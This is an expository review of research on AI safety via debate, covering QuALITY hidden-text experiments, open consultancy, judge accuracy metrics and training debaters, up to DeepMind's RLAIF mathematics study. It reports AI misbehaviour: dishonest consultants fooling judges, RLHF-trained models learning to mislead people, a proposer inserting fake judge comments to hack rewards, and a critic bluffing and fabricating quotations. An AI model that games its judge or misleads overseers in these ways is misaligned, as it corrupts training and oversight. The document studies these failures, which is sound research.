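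After reading both rounds of arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When they saw only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers rewarded caution more strongly. Annotators gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10 and rated the honest side's higher, so poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help.

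### Competitive debaters do better

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers, to take turns as debaters and judges.

In each round, both debaters wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment, ask questions, and say how likely each answer was to be right. The judge also decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. Before the debates, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right in 91% of cases.

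Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The researchers estimated that someone who could read the story would be right about 92.5% of the time. Dishonest consultants were the main problem, fooling the judge 40% of the time.

The ten-point gap is less certain than it looks. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They also treated the debates as independent when they calculated that the gap was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), although many debates shared a story or a debater. They ran further checks to address these problems.

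When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

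### Model debaters catch up

Model debaters gave a clear positive result the following year. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn, and a simple program checked whether each quotation appeared in the story. The researchers selected 21 of 30 recruits as human judges to evaluate debates and consultancies on 47 questions.

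| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges, compared with no help. For the model, this closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. The human figures in the first and last columns are less directly comparable with the others, because the first comes from a separate test with 24 questions and the last is an estimate based on how well earlier readers did on hard QuALITY questions.

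Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with the model judge, compared with 10 with human judges. Part of the reason is that the model judge agreed with consultants too often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the model judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with them is right only half the time.

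Human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, accuracy rose to 94% on the remaining 65% of questions. A developer could use judges' confidence to decide which cases to send to another judge.

### Making debaters more persuasive

If debate works as its proponents hope, judges should become more accurate as debaters become better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this without training any debaters. Their main method was to have a model write several versions of each argument, often 16. Another model, which couldn't see the story, then chose the version most likely to convince a judge. They also tried having a model criticise a draft so that the debater could improve it, but this worked less well than choosing among drafts.

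They then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this help. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither gained from having the easier answer. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to compare players' strength. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). They set the rating of the basic version of Claude 2.1 to 0. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts scored 141, so it should beat that version of Claude about 69% of the time.

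The ratings depend only on which debater the judge believed, so a developer can calculate them without knowing the right answers. The developer could therefore make debaters more persuasive even on questions nobody can answer.

The researchers next had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Greater skill helped both sides, but helped the side with the right answer more. This held for three judge models. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, so choosing the most convincing draft mainly improved their defence of wrong ones.

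There is less evidence from human judges. People judged debates less accurately when the debaters were based on Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were based on GPT-4. But people were about equally accurate with either of the two weaker debaters, even though those debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. The ratings came from model judges, so people and models probably find different things persuasive.

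These debaters may also have been unusually bad at lying. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and some gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because debaters gave up less often on it than on other datasets, since a long story usually contains something that seems to support either side. They left open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

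### Why judges were wrong

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it didn't respond properly to its opponent, and in 25% the judge misread something or missed key evidence. A case could have more than one cause.

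In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the dishonest consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer. Judges asked for such evidence, but when the consultant gave none, they couldn't tell whether any existed.

Michael and colleagues had found a similar but weaker pattern in debates between people. The honest debater used the evidence poorly in 46% of failed debates, and the judge overlooked a clear honest argument in 38%. In a third of the failures, judges ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that had convinced them.

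Both teams saw these results as encouraging, because better debaters should make fewer such mistakes. This is reasonable, but it considers only the honest debaters' mistakes. A researcher who knows the answer and has the story can easily find the quotation an honest debater should have used. It is much harder to tell which lie a dishonest debater should have told, and whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this, and said their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed their best strategies.

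### What changed after 2022

The later studies differed from the 2022 ones in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single difference. Some explanations do fit the evidence better than others.

Michael and colleagues attributed their results to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part. But Khan and colleagues found that people who read a finished debate were as accurate as those who had asked questions during it. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. They were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on.

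The 2022 judges also had genuine quotations, so quotations alone can't explain the change. The writers selected passages directly from the story, and judges could click on a passage to see it in context. Quotations mattered more in the later studies because judges could see no other part of the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, a model judge became less accurate, since a dishonest debater could then invent a different plot.

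Debater skill probably mattered. The human debaters in 2023 had much more practice at arguing than the freelancers, and the 2024 models outperformed the 2023 GPT-4 debaters. But choosing among drafts wasn't essential, because debate still beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with people, which used a version of GPT-4 that didn't do this. Better instructions to the model or clearer questions may have been enough.

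The most important difference between the 2022 experiments and the later studies may be what they compared debate with. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments still had quotations from both sides and could look at the story, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to evidence. In the later studies, judges working alone had no evidence, and judges in a consultancy had only what one side chose to show them. Debate gave judges evidence and arguments from both sides. The two sets of results are compatible, because evidence from both sides may help a great deal even if the arguments about it add little.

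### Better evidence or better reasoning?

This raises the objection that hidden-text debates show how well two opponents can search a story, not how well a judge can follow their reasoning. In a test by Khan and colleagues that supports this objection, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. The arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side explain away inconvenient passages. The researchers didn't run this test with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

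Arnesen and colleagues tested the role of rebuttal more directly, using debaters they had trained to win. In their "double consultancy" setup, two advisers argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in a debate and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge reading both sides, and very little came from rebuttal. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-round debates.

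Debate was a poor substitute for letting the judge read the text. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, about 17 percentage points more than with a debate. Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with two more sets of hidden texts and other models. Every judge did best when it read the text, including the weakest, a model with seven billion parameters. A developer who can show the judge the source would therefore do better to show it than to use a debate.

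Finding evidence is still useful when the source is too long to read. Human debaters in the 2023 study showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average, which was usually enough for the judge to answer correctly. Consultants, who argued without an opponent, showed 5.8%, but their judges were right less often. More quotations weren't necessarily better, and it helped to have an opponent choose some of the evidence.

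But this is a much smaller achievement than the one the 2018 theory describes, where a debater breaks an argument into steps until the judge can see which step is false. In the QuALITY experiments, one debater often just had to find the right sentence, and a program confirmed that it appeared in the text. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate when the judge had the same material as the debaters.

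### Which findings have held up

The accuracy figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Some of the broader patterns have held up better than others.

Debate's advantage over consultancy has held up well when the judge can't see the text. Kenton et al. and Arnesen et al. both replicated it with different debaters. In October 2025, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* used the same design with debaters selected for their persuasiveness.

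Experiments disagree about whether longer debates help. Kenton and colleagues found no difference between one round and three. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained its debaters, found that letting the first debater answer its critic made a deliberately weakened judge more reliable. Debaters may need training to use a reply well.

Later work also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, and that the advantage of defending the right answer didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill. They concluded that the earlier result might not extend far beyond QuALITY.

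*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they argued more persuasively for positions they already held. A model that has just read a short story usually believes the right answer, so it is hard to tell from the QuALITY experiments whether a debater gains its advantage from being right or from believing what it argues. If a model is confidently wrong, its belief could help it mislead the judge.

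In November 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reported that being right gave language models less of a persuasive advantage than it gave people. The models were more persuasive than people overall, and the paper suggests the advantage of truth may shrink as models improve. Another possible explanation it gives is that the models may have argued best for the positions they were biased towards.

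## Debates in which the judge sees the same material

In the hidden-text experiments, a debater could often win by finding the right sentence. When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters have to reason better than the judge and explain their reasoning well enough for the judge to follow. This is closer to the problem debate is supposed to solve, since someone supervising an AI programmer may be able to read the whole program and still not know whether it works.

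It is also harder for debate to improve a judge's accuracy when the judge can see the whole story, because the judge may already be right most of the time, and a debate can persuade them to abandon a right answer as well as to adopt one. A judge who can't see the story does little better than guess, so almost any true information helps.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. The other six, in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters, covered college subjects, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played every debater and consultant, and four models acted as judges.

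On the five text-only datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate after debate than after ordinary consultancy. Some judges were also more accurate after debate than when working alone, but others were not.

| Judge | Compared with the debaters | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
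| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the best guide to oversight, because both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to learn something from them. Debate helped these judges slightly or not at all. The small benefit is uncertain, since a p-value of 0.037 isn't very surprising when researchers test several judges. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference on them (p = 0.11).

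The researchers also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which give a set of rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. This weakens the hope that a judge will recognise a flaw once the other debater points it out. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

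Kenton and colleagues suspect that these models answer questions better than they judge debates because their training contained far more question answering. If so, training them to judge might help. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict tended to make them less accurate, perhaps because they then ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

### The dispute over consultancy

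Debate compares much more favourably with consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant's answer is assigned by coin toss. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen its own answers to the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, it would have been right 84% of the time. A judge who understood nothing and always believed it would then score 84% instead of 50%.

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use this stronger baseline instead. In it, developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible, let it choose a side, and accept its choice. Suppose the best case for the right answer has convincingness c₁ and the best case for the wrong answer has c₂. An adviser trained only to convince the judge will choose the right answer whenever c₁ is greater than c₂. Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance.

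Open consultancy may beat debate on some questions. A debater with an assigned answer can't safely work through a long calculation in front of the judge, because the result may support the other side. An adviser free to choose its answer can do the calculation before choosing. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat debate on the QuALITY stories once developers had trained the adviser, and a 50% chance on graduate-level science questions if the adviser could reason before choosing.

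Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that a judge hearing only one side may not find the truth any more convincing than a lie. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one alone, but in a debate would have to compare the two. Supporters of open consultancy accept that debate will probably work better with very capable AI systems, but they say only experiments can show when the difference starts to matter. Another researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but thought it should be compared with a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers.

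Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by reusing their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only those in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. For open debate, they marked the debater who had that answer as the one making the choice, and the other debater opposed it. Judges were about equally convinced by an open consultant whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

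Overall, judges were at least as accurate with open consultancy as with open debate. Kenton and colleagues revised the consultancy figures upwards in July 2024, after a comment from Roger led them to find a bug. Roger also pointed out that open consultancy is a way to learn what a model believes and can't catch the model's own mistakes. He was more interested in whether a model trained to convince would still argue for what it believes, which these experiments couldn't test because they involved no training.

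### Why accuracy can mislead

A judge who accepts every answer can score well when the adviser is usually right. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, of which 84 are right. A judge who accepts them all scores 84%, while one who accepts 74 of the right answers and rejects eight of the 16 wrong ones scores 82%.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
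| Accepts everything | 84 of 84 | 0 of 16 | 84% | 0.46 |
| Sometimes objects | 74 of 84 | 8 of 16 | 82% | 0.68 |

The second judge is slightly less accurate but far more useful for training, because it withholds the reward from half of the wrong answers. Macro-F1 reflects this by averaging two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is 2h / (2h + f + m), where h is the number of answers of that kind the judge identifies, f is the number of other answers it wrongly puts in that group, and m is the number it misses. The first judge scores 0.91 on right answers but 0 on wrong ones.

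### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compares debate with open consultancy, using macro-F1. In the debates, one model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. Neither had to defend a position it thought was wrong. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

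| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

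The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. For those three pairs, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge reject many more right ones.

The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt for code told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check an example itself, which seems to have made the first pair's judge reject too many correct answers when it had no critic. With a simpler prompt, that pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

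Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reviewed from full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. When a critic was present, this judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

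In every pair, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but two pairs still gained nothing from debate. The gain depended on whether the critic had an advantage over the particular judge. When the researchers replaced the first pair's judge with the same model as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. It shrank because the stronger judge was better at assessing the proposer's answer without a critic, not because debate had become worse.

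Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing all later speeches made no measurable difference in the three pairs that benefited, and the judge gave the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. An independent critic's opinion also mattered more than extra argument. On the code tasks, a second consultant defending its own answer made no significant difference to the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

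In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have done about as well by using its verdict directly. The judge is meant for cases where the developer can't trust the critic, but nobody had trained these critics to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how the judge would handle a misleading critic.

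Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The two pairs without a gain met neither condition, so the results can't show which one mattered. The three pairs with a gain were also the most capable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) found similar variation with a single adviser. One model questioned another about hard academic questions. For some pairs but not others, the answers it accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest.

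Bad answer keys can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate but only 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced the problem to faulty tasks. One task required a series covering every day from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test was written for nine entries instead of ten, so debaters and judges who read the task correctly counted as wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

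### Human judges and what they already believe

Results with model judges may be a poor guide to how well people would judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

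| What people saw | Right before | Right after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No (p = 1.0) |
| A debate, followed by a confidence-weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes (p = 0.028) |

The 16-point gain compares the same people before and after a debate, not debate with consultancy. At the end, 53 of 92 people in the debate group answered correctly, compared with 39 of 80 in the consultancy group, a difference of only nine points. If the two methods were equally good, groups of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and its final score isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

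There was some sign that people had learned about the topic and not just the disputed statement. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic, and 58.4% were right, though this wasn't significantly better than chance. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right overall. Those who reported at least 85% confidence afterwards, just over a quarter of the sample, were right 75% of the time.

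Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both changes were significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 79.0% was not. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significantly. The title's claim that weaker models don't correct themselves is therefore too broad.

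Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy directly in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half of whom accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued about questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was significant.

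Most of that difference came from people with mainstream views, who scored 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The sceptics scored about five points higher after debate, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.2). Consultancy did particular harm when the consultant argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer, and only 40% of those with mainstream views did. Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, so the result has the same weakness as the ordinary consultancy baseline. An adviser free to choose would probably have argued for fewer false claims.

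Neither study tests reasoning alone, because the debaters could also help the judge by supplying missing information, even though no story was hidden. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources, and Opus 4.5 had probably learned facts in training that Carro and colleagues' participants didn't know. The results are therefore more relevant to everyday fact-checking than to a supervisor who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

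### Letting the advisers change their minds

In a debate, the judge must choose between two arguments, even if they are hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have two advisers, who begin with different answers, settle as much of their disagreement as they can. In each round, the advisers look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge reads the exchange.

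On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with standard debate. Part of the gap arises because this method lets the advisers agree. Suppose they agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time, and disagree the other 20%. A judge who accepts any agreement and flips a coin on the rest will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% in a debate where the advisers can never agree.

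The drawback is that the judge depends more on the advisers, since nobody is left to object if they agree on a wrong answer. The method also can't correct mistakes both advisers make from the start, because it only applies when they disagree, and the main analysis assumes that one of them is right. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and argue that dishonest models would be a similar problem for debate. But debate gives an opponent an incentive to expose a lie, which a collaborator lacks. The results are a good reason to let honest advisers cooperate, but they don't show that cooperation can replace debate when a developer doubts the advisers' honesty.

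### Why the results differ

Most of these results can be explained by whether the debaters could tell the judge something it couldn't have worked out alone. This explains why debates between copies of the judge failed in Kenton and colleagues' study, and why debate helped less when Elasky and colleagues improved the judge. It also explains why people who didn't know the facts gained more from Carro and colleagues' debates than most models, which often knew the answer already.

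The judge must also be able to use what the debaters say. The two small Gemma models became less accurate after debates, and the logic puzzles show that even a much stronger judge can miss an error that a debater has correctly identified. Carro and colleagues therefore suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge, but not too much stronger. They call this tentative, and it doesn't fully fit their own results, because the gap in ability was presumably largest for the human judges, who still improved.

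The rest of the disagreement is mostly about baselines. Debate usually outperforms an adviser assigned a random answer to defend, but it less reliably outperforms a judge working alone or an adviser who chooses which answer to defend. The last two comparisons are the ones that matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for a second model.

A developer can test the first two conditions in advance by giving the critic and judge questions with known answers and seeing whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For questions that nobody can answer, the developer has to assume that the critic's advantage and the judge's habits carry over from easier questions.

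## Training debaters to win: persuasion against truth

Most of the debaters described so far were not trained to win. Even Khan and colleagues, whose more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, only chose among the debaters' drafts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has won before. Over thousands of debates, a model may therefore learn to exploit a weakness in the judge that would hardly matter in a single debate.

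### What the pessimists expect

Training rewards debaters only according to the judge's verdict. If a judge accepts careful, correct solutions 70% of the time and confident, wrong ones 75% of the time, training will favour the wrong ones. Pessimists therefore expect the reward to keep rising while the answers get worse. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, described a similar concern that models may learn to persuade faster than they learn to be right when answers are hard to check.

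Irving and colleagues shared this concern in 2018, but their first attempts to address it seemed to make the method worse. One example was to reward both debaters whenever both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could agree on lies that fit together. Irving and colleagues also worried that a very capable system might persuade the judge to do something harmful. If statements are short, this should take several turns, which lets the opponent warn the judge, but that offers little reassurance if one success is enough for the system to escape control.

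A liar may be able to win even when the judge reasons well. Kovařík and Carey modelled a judge who weighs each fact correctly but can consider only a fixed number of them. This limit makes some questions unfair to the honest debater. To show that a bridge is safe, an honest debater may have to show that all 20 of its parts are sound, while the liar only has to avoid helping. The liar can also stall, for example by mentioning that the steel came from a recalled batch, so that the honest debater must spend a turn explaining that the builders replaced it. After enough of these distractions, the judge reaches the limit and goes with a first impression.

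Their model also gives developers a warning sign they can check without knowing the right answer. Suppose the judge gives a claim a 30% chance of being true when one debater speaks last, and 70% when the other does. Whatever the right probability is, at least one verdict must be off by 20 percentage points or more.

### The proponents' reply

Proponents answer that this mostly describes training without an opponent. In a debate, the other side can try to expose any trick that would fool the judge. The debaters are copies of one model, so neither should be much better at lying than the other is at noticing lies. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which they thought would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

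They also pointed out that the debaters choose their own answers, so training never has to reward a debater for defending a false answer. Experiments that assign one debater a wrong answer remove this protection.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest another reason for hope, which doesn't depend on debaters exposing each other's errors. If bold, unsupported claims sway the judge equally whether they are true or false, an adviser with no opponent gets the full benefit of making them. But when two debaters both make them, neither gains an advantage, so they have to compete on something else, such as evidence.

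*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw during a debate helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. It cites research showing that even trained judges make statistical errors and rely too heavily on the first figure they hear.

### Training on stories

Good evidence supports the pessimists' prediction when no opponent is present. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard human-feedback procedure on programming tasks and questions about long texts. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models became better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but not better at the tasks.

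According to Arnesen and colleagues, the first attempt to train debaters for oversight, by Anthropic (2023), did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their own experiment the following year did. They used the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read, and debaters based on a small Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then practised against themselves.

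At each turn of a practice debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate after each one. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the side it argued for, whether or not that side was right. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech over the second with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))). If the judge ended up 70% confident after the first speech and 50% after the second, the model was trained to prefer the first about 80% of the time.

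The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. Judges were four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits in training. Debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which played no part in training, judge the speeches. The debaters who won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation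 was only 0.51, which suggests that they partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

This supports the argument that competition makes tricks less rewarding. It gives less support to the idea that opponents expose lies, because rebuttals had added very little to the judge's accuracy. The test was also easy in one respect, because the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters. In one sample debate, a fully trained debater got stuck repeating the same few words of a quotation dozens of times.

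### Training on mathematics

Google DeepMind put debate to a harder test in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The two models were about equally good at the problems at first, but training soon opened a gap between them.

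One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another, the critic, critiqued it, and the judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The team compared this method with training the proposer alone on the judge's votes, and with training it on the true answers.

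Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and fell, as the pessimists had predicted. The proposer began inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

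With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also stayed about the same. The team found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies.

| How the proposer trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.63% |
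| Judge's votes after a debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Debate raised the peak from 72.63 without a critic to 74.74, a gain of 2.11 points. Training on true answers reached 77.30, which is 4.67 points above training without a critic. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of that gap.

This percentage isn't comparable with those from weak-to-strong experiments, which usually take the weak supervisor's own performance as the baseline. The judge here solved 66.70% of the new problems itself. Measured from that baseline, the same results look much more impressive, with debate recovering 76% of the gap and training without a critic recovering 56%.

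The two-point gain is small, and the team thinks it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so in practice training without a critic could end well below 72.63%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The team pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, but had only one run with true answers. Its estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate had the higher peak is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning could explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

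### Why the critic needed a word limit

The positive result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The critic was supposed to prevent judge hacking but was doing it itself. This also undermines the proposer's training, because the proposer gains nothing by being right if the critic wins whether the solution is right or wrong.

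The team therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle error, which is a serious drawback in a method meant for problems the judge finds difficult. The team thinks that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

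Instructions to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over details such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way.

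The behaviour was worse when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, made up quotations and wrote in capitals, and often swayed the judge. A rebuttal from the proposer restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, even though the proposer also started using capitals and making accusations.

In another test, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed this instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This is encouraging, but the team acknowledges that a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has learned.

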